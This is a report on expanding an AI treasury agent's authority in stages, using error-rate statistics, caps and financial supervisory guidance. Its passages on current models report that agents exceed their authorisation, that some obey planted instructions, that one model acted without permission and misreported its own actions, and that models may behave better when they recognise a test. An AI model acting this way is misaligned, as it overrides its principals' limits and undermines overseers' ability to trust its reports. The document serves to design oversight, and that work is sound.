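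Time saved is the easiest result to measure and the one that companies like to publish. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%* (2026) describes an agent at a commodity trader that does the routine work for bank guarantees, in which a bank promises to pay if the trader doesn't. Cutting amendment time by 80% is valuable if the amendments are correct, but if one has the wrong amount or expiry date, the trader may have to renegotiate it with the bank and the other party. PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) also lists gains from AI that are largely about speed, such as bringing in new clients more than 20% faster and resolving compliance work over 30% faster. Business Standard reports a similar figure, an average of seven minutes per transaction, for Hyundai Card's separate $20,000 stablecoin transfer between two Hyundai Motor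 subsidiaries in July 2026.

If the company measures only time saved, careless reviewing can even look better than careful reviewing. Staff at the example company spend five minutes on each of 30 daily transfers, or 150 minutes a day. If the agent prepares the transfers and a reviewer spends two minutes checking each one, the company saves 90 minutes, or 60%. If the reviewer only glances at each transfer for ten seconds, it saves 145 minutes, or 97%. The company should therefore report time saved, even internally, only alongside the catch rate and the number of errors.

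## Deciding how much evidence a higher limit needs

An agent may finish a three-month pilot without an error because it never makes them, or because its errors are rare and none happened to occur in that time. Before the example company raises a limit, it needs to know how high the error rate could still be after a clean pilot, and how much errors at that rate would cost.

### What a clean record can rule out

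Suppose the agent gets each transfer wrong with probability p, and one error makes another no more or less likely. The chance that n transfers in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the error rate at which so long a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost the same as e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3, and

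p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons, who may otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. If the agent makes one error, the bound is the error rate at which one error or none would happen one time in 20. That rate, p, solves e^(−np)(1 + np) = 0.05 and is about 4.7/n.

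In shadow running, the example company's agent decides on all 40 daily transfers, including the ten larger ones, and produces 2,400 proposals in 60 working days. If all of them are correct, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/2,400, or 0.125%. At that rate, the 30 small transfers a day that the company wants to hand over first could still produce one error in about 27 working days. A single error among the 2,400 proposals would raise the bound to about 0.2%, or one error in about 17 working days.

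But only 600 of the proposals are for larger transfers. The upper bound on their error rate is 3/600, or 0.5%, which at ten a day allows one error every 20 working days. The combined bound of 0.125% doesn't apply to larger transfers alone, because the agent could be making all its errors on them. The company should therefore count the evidence separately for each kind of action. The 1,800 small transfers then have a bound of 0.17%, which is slightly worse than the combined figure and also allows one error every 20 working days.

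Both kinds come out at 20 working days because a busier agent builds up evidence faster but also has more chances to make errors. After a clean period of any length, the bound allows three errors in the next period of the same length, however many transfers the agent makes. To rule out more than one error a year, the company would need three clean years.

### What the calculation assumes

A treasury can easily violate all three conditions that the formula requires. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a business statistics textbook, lists them as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability.

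The company must define an error before it starts counting, so that each proposal either contains one or doesn't. The definition might include any transfer that goes to the wrong account, goes in the wrong direction, or leaves an account short. If staff decide afterwards which mistakes matter, they can produce a clean record by excusing the rest. Reviewers can also miss errors. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch only 80%, then 2,400 proposals with no detected errors count as only 1,920, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.125% to about 0.16%.

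Errors often come in groups. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, describes a scenario in which an employee mixes up two account fields while reconfiguring a system, and many payments then go to or from the wrong account. The example company's 40 daily transfers all rely on the same balance files. If one bad file spoils a whole day's transfers, the company has really observed 60 days, not 2,400 separate cases. Statisticians approximate the cases between these extremes with

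effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of transfers a day and r is the correlation between errors on the same day. With m = 40 and r = 0.1, the 2,400 proposals are worth about 490, and the bound rises to 0.6%. A company with a clean record cannot measure r, because it has no errors to compare, but errors from replay may give a rough idea.

Other statisticians object that the bound is too cautious, because it is the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably possible and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds may backfire when people use them to make decisions, and recommends combining the record with existing knowledge. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting assumption. Two common assumptions, both meant to be neutral, give one error in 2,400 and one in 4,800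 for the same clean record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that caution compounds when people combine bounds. If the company multiplies a bound on the agent's errors by a bound on the share that reviewers miss, the result is much more pessimistic than a 95% bound.

Both objections matter when a company compares the cost of an agent with the cost of its staff, since a pessimistic figure for only one of them would distort the comparison. They matter less when the company sets a limit, because it wants to know how bad things could plausibly be.

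### How often and how much

The expected annual loss is the number of actions in a year, times the error rate, times the average cost of an error. The table compares three actions after 60 working days without an error. At the bound on the error rate, one error could occur every 20 working days for each action, or about 12.5 a year. The table includes supplier payments for comparison, capped at €2 million a day, although they are not on the company's ladder. Overnight borrowing costs 8%.

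| Action | Cost of one error | Yearly loss at the bound | Worst loss in one day under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of €60,000 between own accounts | €13 of interest | €160 | €440 of interest on €2 million |
| Currency trades of €1 million | €10,000, at a price 1% worse than the market | €125,000 | €100,000 on €10 million |
| Supplier payments of €60,000 | €60,000, if the company cannot recover it | €750,000 | €2 million |

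A clean record long enough for one action may be far too short for another. An error a month in transfers between the company's own accounts hardly matters as long as no account runs short. Supplier payments would need a much longer record, or a cap low enough that the company could afford to lose the whole amount.

The last column doesn't depend on the error rate, because the runtime check stops even an agent that gets everything wrong from moving more than the cap in a day. If the check works, the company can rely on this limit without assuming that errors are independent or that next month will resemble the last.

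Citigroup relied on a similar barrier after a human error. In April 2024, Quartz reports, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees assigned to check the transaction missed the mistake, and a third noticed a problem with the bank's balances more than an hour later. In a statement included in Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion*, Citigroup said that it could not have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank. But a barrier helps only if it is low enough to catch smaller errors, and Citigroup had earlier sent $900 million to creditors by mistake, according to NBC Philadelphia.

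A cap on transfers also fails to contain some kinds of loss:

- Market losses can build up. An agent that hedges €10 million a day in the wrong direction has a position of €200 million after 20 working days, and a 5% move in the exchange rate then costs €10 million. The mandate for such an agent needs a limit on the total position as well as on each day's trades.
- Penalties don't depend on the amount transferred. Swift estimates that some of the largest banks pay more than $20 million a year in fees and penalties on payments that get held up.
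- An agent that fails to fund the payroll account moves no money, so it never reaches the cap.

For these losses, the company has to rely on other controls, such as the low-balance alarm, and on evidence about the agent's judgment.

### From small transfers to larger ones

Stage 5 of the example company's ladder raises the limit per transfer from €250,000 to €1 million. By then, the agent has made about 1,900 transfers in stage 4 but none above €250,000, so n is zero for larger transfers and 3/n gives no bound. The company therefore has to argue that the agent will handle a €900,000 transfer as it handled €200,000 transfers, because the software and the data are the same.

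That argument is reasonable for simple faults, such as reading the wrong column of a balance file. It is weaker for problems that depend on the amount. Moving €60,000 out of an account with €2 million rarely causes trouble, but moving €900,000 may leave too little for a payment the agent didn't expect. The bank may also hold a large transfer for its own checks, so the money arrives after the deadline.

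Larger sums also attract attackers. A fraudster who learns that an agent can move €1 million will put more work into deceiving it than he would for €60,000. The earlier error rate no longer applies, because the attacker chooses the documents, looks for the agent's weak points and repeats whatever works. A clean record against weak attacks does not show how often strong ones would succeed. An agent that can only move money between the company's own accounts may still attract someone who wants to disrupt the company's payroll.

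Rare market conditions can cause losses under any limit, but a higher limit allows larger ones. If a severe disruption happens on one working day in 250, a period of 60 working days has a 79% chance of containing none. An agent that fails on every such day but on no others would probably finish the period with a perfect record.

The company can collect some of the missing evidence before it raises the limit. While the agent executes small transfers in stage 4, it can keep deciding larger ones in shadow running. Ten of these decisions a day would add about 640 cases over the stage. If the agent made no errors in them, the upper bound on its error rate would be just under 0.5%. This evidence would not cover transfers that fail or arrive late.

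A model may behave more carefully when it recognises a test, so the company should count staged scenarios separately from real cases. It should give more weight to live decisions where the agent cannot tell whether anyone will review them.

### How well current models stay within their authority

An agent can choose the right amount and still exceed its permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They built 286 tasks in finance, office work, travel and seven other fields, starting from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agent could finish each task without overstepping, but nothing blocked the forbidden action.

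Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and run it step by step. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

These rates don't predict how often a treasury agent would overstep. The researchers based the tasks on situations that had already led agents astray, and they deliberately left out the kind of runtime check that a treasury would use. Several of the comparisons are still useful to a treasurer:

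- Among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. A high success rate therefore does not show that an agent respects its mandate.
- In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. A company that tests only for attacks would miss many failures.
- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. But of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only afterwards in 214. Frequent escalation is reassuring only if it comes before the action.

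Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three runs, so a single pass is weak evidence. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of individual runs, and in all three runs in 63.6% of sets. If the runs had been independent, agents would have succeeded in all three in only about 43% of sets. An agent that succeeds once at a task is therefore more likely to succeed at it again. This means a company gains less evidence from replaying one day three times than from replaying three different days.

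Users report similar problems in ordinary work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 7.5% of the failures involved an agent going beyond its task, 4.2% involved an agent taking a consequential step without permission, and only 1.2% involved an agent asking when it should have gone ahead. These are shares of reported failures, so they do not measure how often agents overstep, and people may be more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question.

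The example company can measure this in its own agent by counting the proposals that the runtime check denies for falling outside the mandate. The check prevents the loss, but each of these denials shows that the agent tried to exceed its authority. If the agent makes no such attempts in 2,400 proposals, the 0.125% bound applies to attempted breaches too.

### Which changes restart the count

The formula assumes a constant error rate, so evidence about one version of an agent may not apply to the next. A more capable model can even be less suitable. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it would go ahead without asking the user for permission and wasn't always honest about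 what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. A company that upgrades its agent because the old one escalates too often may face the same trade-off. It should also count errors from the bank's records, because a model that misreports its actions can hide errors in its own records.

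Newer versions can improve as well. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which one version misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8% of scenarios, while the latest versions did so in under 2%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the models ran without the safeguards of the released products, and that the rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. But such large differences are a good reason not to carry over a record automatically from one version to the next.

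A company may also change its agent's behaviour by rewriting the agent's instructions or moving it to new software, even if the model stays the same. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models know when to ask before acting, found that presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed a single model's rate of choosing to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one software harness and 18.9% in another.

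| Change | What the company does with the count |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions, tools or harness | Starts again at zero |
| Correction of a fault after an error | Starts again at zero |
| New bank or source of data | Starts again for the transfers that depend on it |
| Higher limit per transfer | Starts a new count above the old limit and keeps the old count below it |
| New type of action | Starts a new count for that action |
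| New reviewers | Keeps the agent's count but measures again how many errors they catch |

An agent corrected after an error has made none of the 2,400 transfers on record, so removing the error from the record would not give it 2,400 clean transfers. The company can either keep the old agent, with one error and a bound of 4.7/n, or start counting from zero for the corrected one.

Rebuilding the record from zero after every small edit takes many transfers, so a company might count part of the old record, though no calculation determines the right weight. If it gave 2,400 old transfers a quarter of their weight and added 600 new ones, a clean record would count as 1,200 cases, with an upper bound of 0.25% on the error rate.

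### Fixed samples and early stopping

In the simplest test, the company sets the sample size in advance. To show that the agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 transfers, it needs 3,000 transfers in a row without an error, which takes 100 working days at 30 a day. A good agent can easily fail this test. One that averages one error in 5,000 transfers has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 3,000.

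If the company then restarts the count after each error, almost any agent will eventually complete 3,000 clean transfers in a row. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would need about 19,000 transfers on average, or two and a half years, and its clean run would not show that it had improved.

A sequential test lets the company check the results after every transfer without cheating in this way, because its stopping rules account for the repeated checks. In the best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, the company chooses two error rates beforehand, one low enough to approve (here one error in 5,000 transfers) and one too high (here one in 1,000). After each transfer, it calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at the high rate than at the low one. A correct transfer moves this ratio slightly towards approval, and an error moves it a long way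 back.

If the company accepts a 5% risk of approving the bad agent and a 5% risk of stopping the good one, the rules are roughly as follows:

- It approves the agent after 3,680 transfers without an error.
- Each error adds about 2,010 transfers to that requirement.
- It stops the test if the agent makes two errors in the first 340 transfers, or three in the first 2,350.

A fixed sample that keeps both risks within 5% would need about 9,150 transfers and allow up to four errors. At 30 transfers a day, that would take 305 working days. An agent that made no errors could pass the sequential test in 123 days, and a good agent would need about 185 on average because it sometimes makes an error. The sequential test also ends a bad pilot sooner, which may be worth more than a quick approval.

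Both tests assume that errors are independent, and they show only whether the company has enough transfers. The minimum periods and required events in the company's exit conditions still apply.

### Can a pilot prove that rare losses won't happen?

No pilot of a practical length can show that an agent is safe from rare, large losses. To rule out more than one such loss in ten years, a company would need 30 clean years with the same agent in similar conditions, but it would have replaced the model many times long before then. Treasurers worry most about rare failures that cost millions, and on this view, a perfect pilot shows only that the agent doesn't fail often.

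Supporters of agents can reply that companies have never demanded such proof from people. *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate*, a benchmark from the research organisation APQC, covers 1,686 companies. At the median company, 1.5% of payments to suppliers are duplicates or otherwise wrong. That rate is 12 times the bound for the example company's clean record, and at 30 payments a day it means roughly one error every two working days. But the comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because moving money among 12 known accounts is easier than paying suppliers, which involves invoices and changing bank details.

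Medical research also provides error rates for manual data entry. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled published studies and found errors in 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, and in 0.14% when the data was entered twice. At those rates, about 1.4% of payment forms with five fields would contain at least one error after single entry, and 0.7% after double entry. Typing medical data is not the same as paying bills, but the result suggests that a second entry only halves the errors.

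Large human errors are harder to count. Fortune (2025) reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023, in which it processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), so nobody can calculate a reliable rate for the industry. Anyone who required agents to prove that they cause fewer disasters than people would therefore have no reliable human rate to compare them with.

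The reply is convincing for ordinary errors, and the example company can test it with its own records. If staff made 12 errors in last year's 10,000 transfers, a rate of 0.12%, the agent would need to complete 2,500 transfers of the same kind without an error to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That should take about 63 working days of shadow running, if an auditor judges the staff's and the agent's transfers by the same definition of an error.

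An AI agent can carry a greater risk of large losses than employees with the same error rate. A tired employee may send one payment to the wrong account, but a colleague who prepares the next one probably won't repeat the mistake. A faulty agent can repeat it on every transfer until something stops it. The company should therefore set the agent's cap at an amount it could afford to lose even if the agent's clean record turned out to be luck.

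## Meeting the expectations of supervisors and the law

A bank that sets such a cap may have to justify it to its supervisor. By late 2026, authorities in several countries had published guidance or proposals covering AI agents, but little of it was binding. A bank's legal duties came mostly from older rules on safe banking, technology suppliers, trading controls and the personal responsibility of senior managers.

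These rules cover financial institutions, so no banking supervisor will examine the example company's agent, although the company's banks can set terms before they accept its instructions. If the company's shares trade in the US, its management must assess each year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and an agent that moves cash affects those controls. To see how the banking rules would apply, suppose a US national bank with $80 billion in assets takes an agent in its own treasury through the same six stages.

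### US model guidance leaves agents out

From 2011 to 2026, US banks tested their models under SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered model risk, the danger of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that it generally doesn't apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk.

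SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if a bank breaks the law, or if it manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. If the hypothetical bank gave an untested agent control of its central bank account and then could not settle its payments, arguing that the guidance is voluntary would be unlikely to protect it.

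In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to rely on their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Bowman (2026), explained in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technologies may need a different approach. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now resolve many concerns about agents on their own.

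The exclusion also means that the guidance covers only part of an agent. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A statistical forecast of tomorrow's withdrawals fits that definition. The footnote excludes the AI model that reads the forecast and chooses a transfer, and the runtime check falls outside the definition because it applies fixed rules. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers would test the forecast but skip the part that chooses transfers and the part that blocks forbidden ones, so it should test all three together.

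### Principles worth borrowing

Several principles in SR 26-2 suit a staged expansion, even though the agencies wrote them for other kinds of model. One is that validation generally comes before a model's first use. The bank's agent is first put to real use in stage 3, so someone independent of its developers should have tested it by then. A person still approves each transfer at that stage, but the bank shouldn't delay testing for that reason, since reviewers miss errors too.

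Sometimes a bank can't wait for validation to finish. The agencies give the example of an urgent business need, which could arise in a treasury if a vendor withdraws the tested version of a model at short notice. In such cases, they recommend paying closer attention to the model's limitations, telling those affected about them, and adding controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank could send the new version back to stage 3 with a lower daily cap until the tests are complete.

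When a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, the agencies recommend considering fresh analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. Currency trading is clearly a new use for an agent that has only moved cash between the bank's own accounts. A higher limit is less obviously a new use, but the guidance distinguishes a model's exposure, meaning how much the business depends on its output, from the risk inherent in its design. Raising the daily limit from €2 million to €10 million increases exposure even if the model itself doesn't change, so it deserves its own analysis.

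The agencies also call for "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. A validator who finds a serious fault but cannot delay the next stage lacks that standing. The agencies recognise that a vendor may not reveal its model's code or data, but they still expect the bank to understand how the product works, have someone validate it, and compare its results with actual outcomes.

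These principles don't fully apply to agents. A bank can validate a forecasting model by comparing its forecasts with the actual figures, but it has to validate an agent's whole sequence of steps, including how the agent uses its tools and what it does when a request is denied.

### What US examiners ask about agents

Examiners began asking about AI before they had specific guidance on agents. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the OCC and the Fed were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They also asked about suppliers, human oversight and kill switches, which let staff stop a system immediately.

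By October, US supervisors' questions had turned to agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked what limits banks set, how banks monitor and approve agents' actions, whether they can audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the October questions focused on areas such as cybersecurity rather than treasury. The hypothetical bank could answer most of the questions with its mandate and the log from its runtime check.

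On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners to assess generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The law firm describes four illustrative tiers of risk. In Tier 4, the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In Tier 1, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's finances.

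Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the tiers: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its customer or financial impact, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well staff can explain the output, and where the system came from. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

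This fits the hypothetical bank's rollout, in which the model stays the same while its authority grows. The agent gains autonomy at stage 4, and at stage 5 it can also move more money and trade currencies. Steptoe notes that a change in authority can alter an agent's risk without any change to the model, so a bank that assesses the risk only at the start would be poorly prepared for an examination. The tiers don't fully determine which controls are needed, though, and an examiner could reasonably accept lighter controls for small transfers between the bank's own accounts than for currency trades.

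The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves an action beforehand and one who monitors the system and can step in. Both need the time, information and authority to stop a mistake. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* adds that approval may not count as meaningful oversight if it amounts to little more than clicking a button. A bank can test its reviewers by planting errors and show an examiner the share they catch, which is much better evidence than a long list of approvals.

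Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents among the uses that examiners may look at more closely. The controls it lists include narrow permissions, rate limits, circuit breakers that halt activity automatically, and tested fallback procedures. The OCC also warns about systems that keep running while they do the wrong thing. Software that only checks whether an agent is online would not detect the agent draining an account, so the bank also needs alarms based on account balances.

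The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it or to adopt a separate risk appetite for AI. But examiners will have it at hand, so a sensible bank will prepare for questions based on it. State-chartered banks face a similar document. Steptoe reports that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued an AI framework for state examiners in September 2026.

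### Other US guidance and open proposals

When the agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future", asking banks about model risk generally and their use of AI in particular, including agents. Steptoe's account of regulatory developments in mid-November does not include such a request, so the agencies had probably not published it or its exact questions by then.

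FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published another request, about its examinations of banks' technology, which asks how examiners can distinguish poorly managed or unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. Written conditions for entering and leaving each stage would help a bank show that its experiment is controlled. FedScoop also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the agencies to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If those changes stay, examiners may find it harder to make banks fix weaknesses that have not yet caused a loss.

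US agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on supplier risk, with comments due by 16 November 2026, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Under the proposal, a bank would match its checks to the risk of each supplier and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. The final guidance would not be enforceable either. A bank should still examine the supplier of a treasury agent far more closely than a supplier of office software, because the agent's supplier could change how money moves.

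A bank's supplier may depend on a model from an AI company with which the bank has no contract. Greenberg Traurig stresses that the bank remains accountable for such "fourth parties". National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to consider contract terms on model changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. Notice of model changes matters most when a bank expands an agent's authority in stages, because the bank has to know when to restart its count of error-free transfers.

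The US Treasury took a more detailed approach in February 2026, when it published a voluntary AI risk framework, developed with the financial services industry, that contains 230 control objectives. An institution answers a questionnaire to determine its stage of AI adoption, and more of the objectives apply at later stages. These stages describe how widely the institution uses AI, whereas the stages of a treasury ladder describe what one agent may do. A bank that uses AI in every department could be at an advanced stage of adoption while its treasury agent is still at the replay stage. The bank can use the objectives as a checklist, but its adoption stage is not permission to give the agent more authority.

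### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents, with a 12-month transition period after MAS issues the final version. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS may consider an institution's compliance when assessing its risk.

Under the proposal, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance on an agent would rise sharply between stages 3 and 4 of the ladder, so the same agent would then need stronger testing and monitoring.

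MindForge, an industry consortium that MAS supports, published a handbook in March 2026 to help institutions apply these ideas. It covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. Like SAFR, the Singaporean design for runtime checks, the handbook gives institutions methods they can adapt but creates no legal duties.

### The Financial Stability Board and JPMorgan's response

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published a consultation report on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June 2026. Comments were due by 22 July, and the practices were still proposals when the FSB (2026) posted the comments in August. The FSB cannot impose rules on banks, but national supervisors often draw on its work.

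The FSB's report contains 12 practices, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The first four concern governance across the institution, including the role of the board and senior management in deciding whether, how and at what scale to adopt a technology. The question of scale is the most useful for a treasury, because a board that approved a pilot with a cap of €2 million a day has not approved the same agent at €10 million.

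JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* supports the FSB's general approach but opposes applying the same controls to every agent. JPMorgan wants controls to depend on an agent's autonomy, its access to systems, its effect on customers and markets, and whether the bank can reverse the agent's actions. The argument is sound, but each bank would assess its own risks, and a bank in a hurry could underestimate the risk of an agent. An outside examiner should therefore check both the risk rating and the controls based on it.

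JPMorgan also points out that many sound practices depend on a bank being able to see enough of an agent to test it. When another company supplies the agent, the bank may have only the information that company reveals. JPMorgan asks policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share adequate information. This would shift some of the work to suppliers, which suits JPMorgan as a large buyer of AI. Smaller banks would probably benefit more, because they have even less power to demand such information in a contract.

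JPMorgan's response goes further than many published guides in describing what a bank should monitor. It recommends reviewing how often people approve, change, escalate and override an agent's actions, because the pattern may reveal reviewers who approve everything. It also recommends checking whether an agent can stop safely when a system it needs is unavailable, without repeating the same action. For some actions, it suggests two human approvals or a ban.

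In its response, JPMorgan describes a framework it is building for future, more advanced agents, and says that many of these practices are at an early stage across the industry. The response therefore describes what the bank intends to do, and contains no results to show that the controls work. JPMorgan also has a strong interest in flexible rules.

### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) put Britain's own model risk principles into effect in May 2024, for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA's definition of a model is broader than the American one because it includes models with qualitative output, so it is more likely to cover an AI model that reads balances and recommends a transfer. The principles are supervisory expectations rather than rules, and they include independent validation and a named senior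 manager responsible for the bank's whole approach to model risk.

In Britain, if a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the authorities can take action against the senior manager in charge of that area if they show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. Suppose a British bank moves its agent to stage 4, then breaches its liquidity requirement because of a fault that replay had already revealed. The manager would have to explain why she went ahead. She could support her case with test results, recorded objections and a clear reason for each limit, but not by saying that the agent made the decision.

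The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, also runs a live testing service for AI. Accepted firms can test planned systems in real conditions while discussing their methods with the regulator. This could help a bank that has finished shadow running and needs to know what evidence would convince a supervisor before the agent makes its first independent transfers. Taking part is voluntary and does not mean the FCA has approved the agent, and the firm remains responsible for what happens.

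Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, worried that rapid advances in AI could disrupt markets, are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Stage 6 of the ladder requires a full day's work without the agent, which would be useful evidence for such a plan.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on banks, investment firms, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI agents because it covers all the technology a financial firm depends on. Firms must record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems. A new model version, a new tool for the agent or new limits in the runtime check would each count as such a change.

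DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers. If an agent supports a critical or important function, such as settling the bank's payments, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. A bank that signs an ordinary software contract for a small trial may find at stage 4 that it lacks these rights, when it has less bargaining power. It should negotiate these rights before the trial, even if they cost more.

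The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are mainly systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The Act does not list agents that move a bank's or company's own cash, exchange currency or pay approved suppliers, so an ordinary treasury mandate does not count as high-risk.

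A wider mandate could change that. If a company's agent starts deciding how much credit to give self-employed customers, it may be assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. An agent that pays wages calculated by staff is unlikely to qualify, but one that evaluates employees' performance to set their bonuses could fall under the Act's rules on employment. The company should therefore recheck the classification whenever it adds a new type of action. A low legal classification also doesn't mean the financial danger is low, since an agent that can send €10 million to the wrong payee may fall outside the high-risk category that includes an agent refusing someone a €500 loan.

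### Trading rules as a precedent

Securities regulators have required limits on automated trading for more than a decade, and their rules are the closest binding precedent for a treasury agent's mandate. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that have direct access to a trading venue or give it to their customers. Before orders reach the market, the broker's controls must block duplicates, orders that appear wrong in price or size, and orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit.

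With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, even when a customer's software chooses the trades. Placing limits outside an agent's model follows the same principle. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, come even closer to a staged mandate. They apply to investment firms, including banks, whose software decides details of orders with little or no human involvement. Before such a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must limit:

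- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it may build up
- the number of trading venues it uses

The firm can loosen these limits later, but it has to test the algorithm first, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. Once the algorithm is running, the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. If a strategy repeats the same trade a set number of times, the system has to stop it until a designated member of staff restarts it. The example company's hourly limit on transfers works similarly.

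These precedents support two parts of the ladder. Regulators have long treated pre-trade limits as necessary, even for tested software, and EU law already requires a controlled start. The precedents don't show which limits are right, because firms choose most of the numbers themselves. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that the controls work. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when faulty software caused huge losses at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

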